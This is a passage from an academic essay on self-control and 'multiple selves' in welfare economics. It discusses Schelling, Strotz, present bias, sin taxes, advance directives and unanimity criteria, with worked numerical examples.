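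Schelling asked whether the decision would be easier if Ahab were old and had only a few years left to save. He noticed that he was doing what economists do when they declare comparisons impossible in principle but still give a spare concert ticket to an enthusiast rather than to someone who merely likes music. He inferred that such decisions don't rest on comparisons of utility, and that in Ahab's case he was "taking sides". Since Schelling himself faced no pain, he sided with the Ahab who wanted to live. Whenever he seriously tried to weigh the pain, he felt himself giving in to it, and he stopped in order to keep his resolve.

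This inference is weaker than the rest of Schelling's argument. Someone who had taken the side of the Ahab who wants to live would want the leg burned whether Ahab had three years left or thirty. If the number of years matters to us, or if we would hesitate over a month of burning but not over a minute, we are responding to amounts on both sides, which is already a rough unit comparison. Schelling could reply, like Robbins, that the comparison expresses our values and states no fact. But then his examples show that such comparisons are hard to justify, and he can't also say that we make none.

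Schelling's warning about bias is more persuasive. He thought that the self that sets the alarm clock understands how unpleasant it is to get up, but he pointed out that he was not in bed when he said so. He wrote only when he was awake, so the self that wanted to sleep "goes unrepresented". Bystanders also have their own interests, since they want other people to drive carefully, control their tempers and finish their work. They would help a man stay sober for the sake of his wife and children even if they believed his true self came out only when he drank.

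Strotz and Schelling usually find it easy to side with one of a person's selves. If a man is freezing to death in the woods, feels no cold and tells us to leave him alone, we should try to get him moving. The choice is harder when someone who starves herself to look like a film star occasionally decides to enjoy a good meal with friends. Schelling is equally unsure about the man who impulsively gives his overcoat to a shivering stranger and regrets it later.

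### Two authentic selves

If we knew which self was the real one, we might not need to compare them. Schelling considered this idea through the case of a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die, says at midday that he is relieved nobody took him seriously, and pleads again the next night. Perhaps the night self is in agony and the day self has a short memory. Perhaps the day self is so frightened of death that it keeps the patient alive to suffer. Or perhaps the night self is in a gloom that it doesn't realise will end at dawn.

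But both selves may be authentic. Schelling compared them to conjoined twins who live or die together but don't share pain, and who sleep at different times. One twin asks for life and the other for death. If both deserve recognition, he wrote, "the issue is distributive, not one of identification". Doctors then have to ask how to be fair to two parties with opposite needs. They might try to maximise the sum of the selves' utilities, but neither self cares about that sum, because each wants its own plea granted.

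Looking for the authentic self does not avoid the comparison unless the search ends in certainty. Let p be the probability that the night self is the authentic one. Let N be how bad it would be to refuse the night self's plea if that self is authentic, and D how bad it would be to grant the plea if the day self is. Granting it has the smaller expected cost only if

pN > (1 − p)D.

If p is one half, this means N is greater than D, which is the same unit comparison we need to add up the utilities of two authentic selves. The comparison is unnecessary only if p is 0 or 1. Schelling made the same point without symbols when he said that we need a common scale in both approaches.

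He also found that people's answers depend on how he described the patient. When he presented two equally strong desires, one for life and one for death, they sided with life. Accounts of actual patients often suggest a steady preference for death combined with a horror of dying. Described that way, the patient resembles Ahab, who can get permanent relief only by enduring something brief and terrible, and in Ahab's case we are inclined to overrule the terror. These remarks came from discussions, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that our first sympathies are an unsafe measure of what is at stake for each self.

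Doctors who allow a patient to die also lack the usual reassurance, because he can neither thank them nor complain afterwards. By contrast, if a patient who can't have an anaesthetic signs a request that surgeons ignore his later screams, Schelling expected them to comply, knowing that the self who signed would soon be back in charge. And someone who has made a friend promise to disregard any change of mind may later plead that his earlier self couldn't have known what he knows now.

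### Why the law won't enforce a vow

As Schelling described US law in 1982, someone can't check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind the managers to hold him there. He can agree to pay them only if they succeed in keeping him, but if he asks to leave, they have to let him, even though he earlier asked them not to. He can't sue them afterwards for letting him go.

In law, a promise needs an addressee who can insist on it, and only the addressee can release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to himself is his own addressee, so he can release himself whenever he likes. The legal scholar Charles Fried gave Schelling the word "vow" for a promise to oneself. A person can bind himself by joining the army, because the army has its own interest in keeping him. Strotz noted that courts often refuse to enforce agreements resembling bondage, and he compared such an agreement to an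 electorate voting itself into a dictatorship.

Treating the selves as two people would not make the vow easier to enforce, because the earlier self would then be binding someone who never agreed to it. Yet courts hold people to ordinary contracts that their earlier selves signed, and for that purpose they treat the selves as one person. A court that refuses to enforce a vow is not neutral either, since its refusal favours whichever self is in command when the time comes to act. The law openly favours the self that wants to live when it forbids others to assist a suicide. Waiting periods, as for some legal transactions, favour the calmer self less openly, but they work only if the impulsive self doesn't outlast the delay.

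Schelling imagined ways to give vows legal force. A man who had given up smoking might grant the police a permanent warrant to search his house for cigarettes, or offer a reward to anyone who caught him with one. He then listed the dangers. The wrong self might get to the courthouse first. The man might learn that he was dying of something else and might as well smoke. Employers, judges or spouses might demand "voluntary" vows, as when a Los Angeles judge offered a woman probation if she agreed to sterilization. Schelling recommended cautious trials with safeguards, and expected a settled legal philosophy to take years or generations. Partisan Review said the law is probably right, for the most part, to stay out of such disputes, but added that friends of a dieter can't be so detached.

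### How literally to take the two selves

Schelling's main evidence for speaking of two selves was that people use the same tactics on themselves as on others. Parents put mittens on a child who scratches in its sleep, and an adult with hives can put mittens on himself. Schelling called managing oneself and managing others alike but not identical.

As Fontaine (2024) recounts in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Schelling first studied how negotiators and governments influence one another by giving up options. He applied the idea to self-control while serving on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse from 1976 to 1982. His view of the self set him apart from his colleagues there. The psychologists were more inclined to associate two selves with psychotic disorder, and the sociologists preferred explanations based on social interaction.

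The tactics show that a person can predict and obstruct his later self much as he would a rival, but not that he is unable to compare what the two selves stand to gain. A parent who ties mittens on a child to stop him scratching is managing someone else, yet she still judges that the relief of scratching is worth less than avoiding an infection.

In the Tanner Lectures, Schelling insisted only that it is useful, for some purposes, to view people as if they were two rival selves. But the more he thought about it, the less reason he saw to rule out that they literally are. He imagined a lobotomy that doctors could switch on and off, and speculated that changes in body chemistry might also produce different individuals in one body. If that were literally true, comparing the selves would be an interpersonal comparison by definition. The weaker "as if" claim is about how people behave, so it would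 take a separate argument to show that the selves' satisfactions cannot be compared.

### Arrow's conditions inside one person

Arrow's theorem applies to any list of rankings that someone wants to combine into one, even if the rankings all belong to the same person. Schelling suggested that for some decisions a person is more like "a small collectivity" than like the textbook consumer, and he expected such a person's choices to violate transitivity sometimes.

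May (1954) had already argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have circular preferences. Fishburn describes May's experiment in *Nontransitive Preferences*. May asked 62 college students to choose between pairs drawn from three hypothetical marriage partners, who ranked in a different order on each attribute. Partner x, for example, was the cleverest and the plainest, and came second in wealth.

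| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. A student who always prefers the partner with two advantages out of three will therefore prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Marquis de Condorcet had described the same kind of cycle among three voters in 1785. Seventeen students had this cycle, and the other 45 had transitive preferences.

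If the cycles were random slips, one would expect a few students to cycle in the opposite direction, and none did. But 17 out of 62 is weak support for May's conclusion that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately. The other 45 students matter just as much for the analogy. They may have let one attribute decide, which would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. Or they may have asked how much plainer x is than z and whether x's extra intelligence makes up for it. Arrow's independence condition excludes that kind of information, but people use it all the time when they choose for themselves.

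Vienneau (2015), in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, wonders whether voting procedures other than majority rule might suit a person with several selves. One well-known procedure gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It doesn't help here, because each partner gets three points. To break the tie, we would have to know how large the differences in preference are.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in a 1986 chapter called *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. The title refers to Faust's complaint that two souls live in his breast. Each self or point of view has a ranking, and the person as a whole needs a complete and transitive one that respects unanimity. According to *Plural identities and preference formation*, even if the separate rankings have gaps, one of a person's identities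 still dictates the overall ranking under conditions only slightly different from Arrow's.

But the conditions are less compelling inside one person. A society has reason to want a rule that works for any preferences its citizens might have, whereas a person only has to deal with the selves she has. In the 100-unit example, a single formula generates all three selves. Non-dictatorship is also easier to give up, since many people would admire a man whose conscience always prevailed over his appetite, though we object to one citizen always prevailing over the others.

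Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to Schelling's hardest cases. It requires at least three options, and Ahab has two. May's students had all three criteria in mind at once, while Schelling's selves take turns and never weigh anything together. Ahab's case is hard because we lack a way to compare units of utility between his selves, and that problem would remain without Arrow's theorem.

Combining judgements about two options can still give conflicting results. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes a voter who compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each. By three of the criteria, X is better on two issues and Y on one, which is a different issue for each criterion. By the other two criteria, Y is better on every issue. If the voter first decides which candidate each criterion favours, X wins by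 three criteria to two. If he first decides which candidate is better on each issue, Y wins every issue by three criteria to two. The same could happen to a person with five moods and three things to decide.

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) asked whether we are right to think individual choice is so much easier to deal with. Philosophers and economists often assume that a person's choices accurately reflect his values, and that if the choices are consistent we can derive a utility scale from them. In the 100-unit example, the woman's consumption fits fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1. An observer who took these weights for her values would be recording the outcome of a conflict between her selves, and her first self rejects those weights.

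The economist James Buchanan objected to Arrow that a society is not an agent, so we have no reason to expect it to have a preference ordering. Levi (1982) considers the reply that groups are sometimes agents, because they make choices to promote given ends. Applied to a person, Buchanan's objection would be that the warm boy and the cold boy don't need a joint ranking either, and can take turns. They did take turns, but the cold boy never got his blanket because only the warm boy was ever in command at bedtime.

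## The view that one self has authority over the others

If one of a person's selves had the right to decide for all of them, nobody would have to compare the selves' utilities. Friends, doctors and courts would only need to know which self had that right. Strotz tentatively proposed trusting people's decisions about years still some way off, which gives one self this kind of authority. He would let the Mr. Smith of 1956 divide his money between the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970, and bind himself to that decision, because nobody else is better placed to weigh the two. Strotz worried about decisions that bring pleasure now and harm later, so he judged a precommitment by whether the period it covers begins now or later. A contract to save from 1958 onwards would be good, and a loan to pay for tonight's party would be suspect.

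In the 100-unit example, this means trusting the first self to divide whatever she leaves between the second and third periods. She would divide it equally, so the second self isn't allowed to take the extra 8.3 units. But we shouldn't trust the first self's decision to consume 50 units herself.

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, called Strotz's remarks sensible but pointed out that his model doesn't justify them, because in it doing what is best by today's preferences is always rational and no day's preferences are better than another's. They imagined a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but will prefer meat at dinnertime, and asked what he should buy if he shops at three knowing this. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He would do well to phone in his order at three. Both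 men foresee a change of preference, but only the second regards his later preference as a bias. Precommitment makes sense for him because he judges his earlier preference to be right.

### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler explained that judgement by adding another party to Strotz's model. Their person consists of a "planner" and one "doer" for each period. The doer in period t controls consumption c_t and cares only about the immediate satisfaction Z_t(c_t). The planner has preferences over all the doers' satisfactions, represented by V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T). Strotz's selves each care somewhat about the others, but no one has authority over them all. The planner has that authority over the doers, which makes it the referee Schelling could not find. Because the planner is present at the same time as the doers, a person can want a cigarette and disapprove of wanting it in the same moment.

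"An Economic Theory of Self-Control" compares the planner to the head of an organisation whose staff have aims of their own, and notes that people control themselves in much the way organisations control their staff. This does not show that the planner has a right to rule. An employer's authority rests on ownership and on contracts that the staff have signed, whereas the doers have not agreed to any contract. The model also does not determine how much weight the planner should give each doer. Suppose each doer's satisfaction, Z, is ln c, where c is that doer's consumption. If the planner's utility, V, is Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃, she wants to divide the 100 units equally. If V is 3Z₁ + 2Z₂ + Z₃, she wants 50/33.3/16.7, which is what the woman consumes without any planner. Either way, the planner makes a unit comparison between the doers, and we would need some other reason to think it is correct.

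### The long-run criterion

In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) defend a criterion that doesn't need a planner. They judge a person's life by her own β-δ formula with β set to 1, and call the result "long-run utility". This keeps whatever ordinary discounting δ expresses and removes only the extra weight on the present. Their reason is that the person herself weighs the periods this way when all of them are still ahead of her. In an earlier article, *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005), they described present bias as a preference that people "disagree with at every other moment of their lives".

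In the 100-unit example δ is already 1, so the long-run criterion is to maximise ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃, which is largest when each amount is a third of the total.

| | 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 50/25/25 | 50/33.3/16.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | **10.52** | 10.35 | 10.23 |
| First self | 7.01 | **7.13** | 7.07 |
| Second self | **5.26** | 4.83 | 4.91 |
| Third self | **3.51** | 3.22 | 2.81 |

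The second and third selves like equal thirds best of these three courses because they inherit more, but no self would choose equal thirds if it were up to her. The first self would choose 50/25/25. The second self, with 66.7 units left, would take 44.4 and leave 22.2. The third self would have liked the others to save everything for her. The first self even prefers what happens without a lock to equal thirds, so a government that imposed equal thirds could not claim to be helping her carry out her plan.

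Rasmusen (2008), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, distinguishes two criteria. One maximises the utility of the earliest actual self, which gives a 50/25/25 split across the three periods. The other maximises the utility of an imagined self who exists before the first period and has no pleasures of her own at stake. Her β reduces the weight of all three periods equally, so it doesn't affect her choice, and she picks equal thirds.

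Defenders can reply that the invented self is close to a real one. Most people who are about to spend money also existed the day before, and the day before, the woman would have given all three periods the same weight. This reply extends Strotz's proposal to every pair of dates, since for each pair it uses the preferences the person has while both dates are still some way off. Her earlier preference is a good reason to distrust the first self's choice to take 50 units.

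The β-δ model doesn't establish that people disagree with their present bias at *every* other moment, because those moments include later ones. It doesn't specify, for example, whether a woman of sixty would wish that she had spent less at thirty and more at forty. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) cites Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's complaint that economists lack the information to say how people value their past consumption. If the woman remembers an extravagant year at thirty with pleasure, her later self may agree with the self who spent the money.

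Other economists object to giving an earlier self any authority. Caliendo and Findley quote Gul and Pesendorfer, who found it odd to have a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". Ariel Rubinstein called the choice of the first self arbitrary. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that economists have not agreed on a criterion, but they expect long-run utility to prove the best single criterion and point out that it often leads to the same conclusions as consulting all the selves.

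Caliendo and Findley found that if a sophisticated person has enough selves, the plan preferred by a self who exists before the first period makes every later self better off than they would be without commitment. Three selves are too few in the 100-unit example, since the first self loses. If the 100 units are spread over four periods instead, the selves consume 40/30/20/10 without commitment. The first self values this at 8.04 and equal quarters at 8.05, and the later selves also prefer equal quarters if they don't care about past consumption. With more periods, each self controls a smaller share of the total and suffers more from the others' overspending. For β from 0.2 to 0.8, Caliendo and Findley found that the number of selves required is between four and nine, depending partly on how much the selves value the past.

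This is a strong defence of the long-run plan in such cases, but it makes the long-run self's authority unnecessary. If every self prefers the plan, we can recommend it without deciding whose preferences take priority.

### Taxes on cigarettes and potato chips

Economists have used these criteria to justify taxing goods that people enjoy now and pay for later. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a packet of potato chips costs p, gives a pleasure v at once, and does harm c to the eater's future health. By her long-run preferences she should buy it if v is greater than c + p. In the shop she buys it if v is greater than β(c + p). (The price is inside the brackets because money spent on chips is money she can't spend on something else later.)

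Let p be 1, c be 3 and β be 0.8. In advance, she wants to buy chips only when v is above 4, but in the shop she buys them whenever v is above 3.2. A tax of 1 raises the total cost from 4 to 5, and 0.8 × 5 is 4, so in the shop she now buys chips exactly when v is above 4, as she wanted in advance. The government returns the revenue to consumers in equal shares.

The tax also affects people with no present bias, who already weighed the harm correctly. Such a person now goes without packets that are worth between 4 and 5 to him, so he loses at most 1 on each. He may still gain overall, because people with present bias eat more chips and pay more of the tax, while he gets the same refund. O'Donoghue and Rabin also proposed a licence that people could buy in advance to exempt themselves from the tax. If everyone knew exactly how much they would enjoy chips in future, a one-cent licence fee would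 be enough to deter anyone who didn't want her future self to buy them, since the licence would be worthless to her. But people who apply when they are hungry may overestimate how much they will want chips later.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi made a similar case for large cigarette taxes in 2001. As Rasmusen describes it, they chose the tax that maximises the first self's utility. He notes that this criterion leaves out the later self, who bears the damage. A man with no present bias might still give the next period a tenth of the weight of this one. Suppose a cigarette gives him 1 unit of pleasure now and 9 units of harm in the next period. He smokes because 9 × 0.1 is less than 1. His earlier self would have agreed, so the criterion offers no reason to tax him, and a law meant to protect people from lung disease needs a different justification in his case.

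There is some evidence that cigarette taxes help smokers. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a study of Canadian survey data by Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, which found that higher local cigarette taxes made people happier. But reported happiness is a different standard from long-run preference. If we judge the tax by reported happiness, we can support it without giving any self authority over the others.

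*Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* estimates that the best federal tax on sugary drinks in the United States is 1 to 2.1 cents per ounce. The estimate uses purchase records and a survey that measured both self-control and knowledge of nutrition. Taxing drinks because people lack knowledge requires a different argument from taxing them because people lack self-control. Someone who doesn't know what sugar does to her is making a mistake by the standards of all her selves, but someone who knows and drinks it anyway is making a mistake only if her long-run preferences are the right standard.

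### Strategic selves and second-order desires

Setting β to 1 does not help with Schelling's smoker and abstainer if they differ in what they value as well as in how they discount. In a footnote to his lectures, Schelling reported a test that the philosopher Jon Elster had proposed for such cases. Typically, only one of the selves plans ahead and arranges to restrict the other. A man who wants to stop drinking foresees what he will do at the party, but when he wants a drink, he thinks only about the drink and at most deceives himself for the evening. Elster took this asymmetry as a reason to regard the planning self as the authentic one.

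Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, replied that impulsive selves can plan too. The sociologist Robert Merton studied people who contributed to a radio appeal for war bonds in the Second World War, and found that some had telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Cowen also imagined a drinker who agrees to be on call at weekends, which gives him an excuse to avoid alcohol-free camping trips.

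Elster said only that the asymmetry is typical, so a few exceptions don't refute him. The more serious problem is that skill at planning doesn't show that the plan is good. The woman who starves herself to look like a film star may plan every meal, while the self that enjoys dinner with friends acts on impulse, so the starving self is the authentic one by Elster's test. Cowen thought that a person's rules can become too strong, and gave the example of Immanuel Kant, who timed his days to the minute and suppressed coughs by force of will. Cowen wrote that our impulsive selves are "responsible for much of the fun we have".

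In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a test that doesn't automatically favour restraint. People have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt held that the addict makes that desire his own by wanting it to win. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded, so the same test favours his craving.

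This fits the smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing that he didn't want it. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and asked why it should have special authority. The difficulty is greater when selves alternate. A timid man who drinks may despise his sober caution while he is drunk and be ashamed of his drunkenness the next morning. Each self then has a second-order desire against the other, so second-order desires don't settle which self should have authority.

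### Advance directives

Doctors face this choice when a patient has left instructions that she now rejects. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder signs a request while she is well for her psychiatrists to treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the sirens. When Schelling lectured in 1982, American law enforced neither such a request nor a dieter's agreement with a weight-loss camp. An institution could hold someone against his will only if he was dangerous enough to qualify for involuntary commitment. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have since given such requests legal force.

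The case for honouring the request is strong, because the self who signed it has the better claim by every test so far. The woman may have been through several episodes, in which case she knows more about what she is refusing than Ahab did about the iron. She will also return to her usual state and have to live with the debts and broken friendships.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, helps to explain why by distinguishing our beliefs about what will happen from how much we value the possible results. Our preferences depend on both. If the woman gives away her savings because she believes she can't run out of money, her doctors can overrule her without rejecting any of her values. If she understands the consequences and prefers elation to calm, they need a further reason to side with the self who signed.

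Dementia is a harder case because the earlier self won't return. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient called Margo. She had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy, turning the pages of mystery novels and painting the same picture again and again. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had years earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

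Dworkin would respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying what one does, from critical interests, in having one's life as a whole go well by one's own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. The woman who signed the document could form such a view, and Dworkin thought her right to decide how her life should end survives the loss of her capacity to decide.

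The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat Margo. She replied that many people don't live by an overall conception of their lives, and that people who sign such documents may know little about what dementia will be like for them. Above all, she thought that doctors should not withhold treatment from a contented patient for the sake of values the patient no longer holds.

Dresser's objection also exposes a weakness in the tests. Margo cannot plan strategically, and she probably has no view about which of her desires should win. Her earlier self does better on both tests, but only because they measure abilities that the disease has taken away. This result doesn't show that Margo's enjoyment matters less.

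Pettigrew draws a related point from helping to run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities. Some members need help foreseeing the consequences of a choice, but carers are rarely tempted to replace the members' aims. These members have no earlier, more capable self to compare them with. Pettigrew suspects that we dismiss the wishes of people with dementia because we see them as diminished versions of who they used to be.

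He does allow earlier selves some claims on later ones. If a woman spent decades building an estate for her family, her later self may owe it to those earlier selves not to leave everything to a charity she has just heard about. He is less sure about a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed, since it is hard to find a sacrifice his earlier selves made that would oblige him not to ask. Giving Margo antibiotics seems closer to the priest case than to the estate case. The woman who signed cared how her life would end, but that concern alone doesn't mean Margo owes her anything.

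### Whether anyone can judge impartially

Schelling warned that he wrote only when he was awake, and a similar caution applies to anyone who designs one of these tests. People who favour planning do so while they are making plans, not while they are in pain. Schelling imagined that he and Ahab were both about to be burned, in adjoining rooms. Would we ignore his pleas for himself but ask for his advice about Ahab? If we distrust his advice because of pain, we still have to explain why we should trust the advice he gives when he is comfortable.

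One reply is that the judge can be one of the selves if she has nothing to gain from the dispute. The first self will consume none of the 50 units she divides between the second and third periods, so she is like the person who gives the concert ticket to Anna or Ben. This is the best argument for Strotz's proposal, and it works well when the selves share one utility function and differ only in their position in time. It works less well for the self that sets the alarm clock, because she wants the next day's work done and doesn't yet feel the cold floor.

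The economist Robert Sugden objects more broadly that most economists who try to correct people's mistakes without imposing values on them assume that each person contains a rational agent, whose "latent" preferences those mistakes conceal. Thoma (2020) replies that Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which starts from people's choices, withstands this criticism, but only if economists fundamentally rethink why they measure welfare as they do. Even on this defence, economists can't simply claim to have discovered what the person really wants.

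Could brain scans settle the matter? Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers two explanations of why people take up smoking. One is that the smoker is carrying out a consistent plan for her whole life. The other is that cigarettes and other cues temporarily reduce the weight λ that she gives to her long-run utility u^L, so that she acts on

λu^L + (1 − λ)u^S,

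where u^S is her short-run utility. Both explanations can predict the same purchases, the same response to an expected price rise, and the same stated wish to quit. But they imply different patterns in the brain's response when a reward is better or worse than expected. In principle, brain data could therefore show which explanation is right.

Zhu sets four conditions for using such data to judge what is good for someone. The measurement must track the quantity in the model across more than one kind of experiment. The data must rule out rival models that would lead to different judgements about welfare, or the researcher must acknowledge those that remain. The researcher must state and defend a standard of welfare. Any policy must use the evidence in a fair and practical way. Studies of smoking don't yet meet the first two conditions, because they mostly record how smokers react to pictures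 and other cues, or how animals respond to nicotine, rather than what happens when people decide to buy cigarettes.

Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The government judged it by health outcomes, not brain measurements, and valued each year of healthy life gained at £70,000. Better scans might have strengthened the government's claim that addiction distorts young people's choices, but as Zhu argues, no data could have settled which standard to use. Even if a scanner showed λ falling whenever a smoker saw a cigarette, someone would still have to argue that acting on a low λ is a mistake. The same fall might occur when a woman leaves her desk to dance at a wedding, and few people would call that a mistake.

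## The view that only agreement among the selves counts

We could recommend a change only when none of the selves objects to it, instead of giving one self authority. We would then not have to decide whether a woman's planning self is wiser than her spending self, or whether one gains more than the other loses. Doubling one self's utilities would make no difference, because the rule depends only on which course each self prefers.

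Economists call this the multi-self Pareto criterion. It applies the Pareto criterion to one person's selves at different times instead of to Anna and Ben. One course of action is better than another if at least one self prefers it and none prefers the alternative.

The view that only agreement counts doesn't help the sailors holding Ahab down, because one Ahab wants the iron and the other doesn't. But selves that disagree about how to divide something may still have interests in common.

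### What the three selves agree on

In the 100-unit example, assume that no self cares about periods that are already over. Without a lock, the selves end up at 50/33.3/16.7. Here are their utilities for that outcome and three alternatives.

| | 50/33.3/16.7 | 48/32/20 | 45/29/26 | 50/25/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 7.07 | 7.10 | 7.12 | **7.13** |
| Second self | 4.91 | 4.96 | **5.00** | 4.83 |
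| Third self | 2.81 | 3.00 | **3.26** | 3.22 |

All three selves prefer 48/32/20 to what actually happens. The first self gives up 2 units, the second gives up 1.3, and the third receives 3.3. Both earlier selves care about the third, and each is willing to contribute if the other does.

They can't carry out this bargain unless someone holds the second self to 32. If the first self consumes 48 and leaves 52 unprotected, the second self takes 34.7 of the 52, and the first self would have done slightly better to consume 50. The first self could enforce that limit with a lock, but if she has a lock she will use it to get 50/25/25, which the second self likes less than having no lock at all.

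The criterion can't rank 48/32/20 against 50/25/25, because the first self prefers 50/25/25 and the second prefers 48/32/20. It also can't rank 50/25/25 against the outcome without a lock, so under it, neither giving the woman a lock nor breaking one she has already used is an improvement. Arrow's complaint that such a criterion treats the status quo as sacred applies to her as much as to a society.

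The selves can also do better than 48/32/20, since all of them prefer 45/29/26. No further change would suit everyone. Provided she consumes something in every period and uses up the 100 units, a division is optimal exactly when

c₂ ≥ ½c₁ and c₃ ≥ ¼c₁ + ½c₂.

If the first condition fails, the first self wants to move something to the second period. If the second fails, the first two selves would both gain by jointly giving something to the third. Unanimity gives a good reason to reject 50/33.3/16.7, but it is a weak guide to what should replace it, because many divisions meet both conditions, including 50/25/25 and equal thirds.

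### When unanimity supports the long-run plan

The selves agreed on the long-run plan when there were four of them but not when there were three. Caliendo and Findley explain why the number of selves matters with a second example, in which utility is proportional to the quality of the fruit.

A tree bears one piece of fruit each period. The owner can eat it at once, for a satisfaction of ½, or let it ripen for one more period, for a satisfaction of 1. After that it rots. If β is 0.4, every self eats the fruit unripe, because ½ now is worth more to her than 0.4 × 1. Before the first fruit appears, the owner would prefer always to wait.

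If the tree lives for only two periods and bears a single fruit, the first self gets ½ by eating it now and values waiting at 0.4, so she rejects the patient plan. If the tree lives for three periods and bears two fruits, the patient plan gives her nothing now and a ripe fruit in each of the next two periods, which she values at 0.8. Without commitment, she gets ½ now and an unripe fruit next period, together worth 0.7 to her, so she and the later selves all prefer the patient plan. She still gives up one unripe fruit, but more of her later selves wait in return. If β is only 0.1, the tree has to live for eleven periods before she agrees.

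Such agreement justifies the long-run plan only as an improvement on having no commitment. The selves may all prefer other plans to no commitment too, and they will disagree about which plan is best.

### Paying an earlier self to give up a vice

The unanimity criterion can also support a ban on something harmful if the earlier self receives compensation. The smoker in the last section had no present bias, but he gave the next period a tenth of the weight he gave the current one. He therefore accepted 9 units of later harm for 1 unit of immediate pleasure. A ban without compensation would hurt the self who smokes, so the criterion would not support it.

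Rasmusen combines the ban with a payment from the later self to the earlier one. Suppose the payment is worth 2 units to either self, ignoring interest. The later self avoids 9 units of harm and pays 2, so he gains 7. The earlier self loses 1 unit of pleasure, receives 2 in money and counts a tenth of his later self's gain, so he gains 1.7. The two selves never meet, but a government could arrange the exchange by subsidising the man when he is young and taxing him when he is older.

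In Rasmusen's model, such a bargain exists if each unit of pleasure causes more than 1 + r units of later harm, where r is the interest rate. This condition does not depend on the present bias β. Unanimity can therefore justify interfering with someone who never breaks a plan, which the long-run criterion can't do.

The model assumes that the man can't borrow and that he isn't saving. If he can borrow freely, he may already have spent his later self's income, which leaves the later self nothing to pay with. If he is saving, he is already passing money forward and doesn't value getting it back. Rasmusen suggests that the argument applies best to young or poor people, because lenders often turn them down.

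Many economists would approve of the ban even without the payment, provided that the later self *could* have compensated the earlier one. If the later self would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that the earlier self values at $5,000, these economists would count the ban as a gain. But if nobody pays, the earlier self loses. Approving the ban then means using dollars as a common unit between the selves, and unanimity was attractive because it didn't need one. Rasmusen concedes that people are probably drawn to such tests by utilitarianism.

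### Judging by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted a criterion that refers only to choices, so that economists need not say what a self is or how to measure well-being. They define x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, no matter when or how she makes the choice.

This relation can't contain a cycle. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If she were offered all three, she wouldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. She would have to choose nothing, which Bernheim and Rangel rule out by assumption.

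If every self can choose from every set of options, their definition amounts to the multi-self Pareto criterion. The condition holds for a shopper whose choices depend on some arbitrary number she has just seen, because we can treat her as having a different self for each number, and any of them could face any choice. It doesn't hold for a present-biased person, because her second self can't choose what she consumed in the first period.

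For her, Bernheim and Rangel treat a whole life's consumption as one choice, which she may make in a single step or in many. If u(0) = 0 and there are three periods, she never chooses y when x is available exactly when

u(x₁) + βδu(x₂) + (βδ)²u(x₃) > u(y₁) + βδu(y₂) + βδ²u(y₃).

The right-hand side is the first self's utility from y. The left-hand side applies β twice to the third period, which makes it lower than her utility from x, so her utility from x has to exceed her utility from y by a margin.

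The condition is very hard to meet. Let utility be √c, with β at one half and δ at 1, and compare consumption of 55/33/22 over three periods with 50/30/20. The first gives 10 per cent more in every period, yet the woman will sometimes choose the second. Suppose she can lock in 50/30/20 now, or consume 55 and leave her second self to choose between 33/22 and a single treat of 66 with nothing afterwards. The second self would take the treat. The first self foresees this. She values 55/66/0 at 11.5 and 50/30/20 at 12.0, so she locks in 50/30/20, even though 55/33/22 was available.

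With logarithmic utility and no limit on conceivable consumption, the criterion can't rank any two courses that give her something in every period. The agreement of all three selves on 48/32/20 then has no effect on the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving. They also prove that competitive markets are efficient by this standard however oddly consumers behave, but this offers limited reassurance because the standard ranks so few options.

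### Discarding some choices as mistakes

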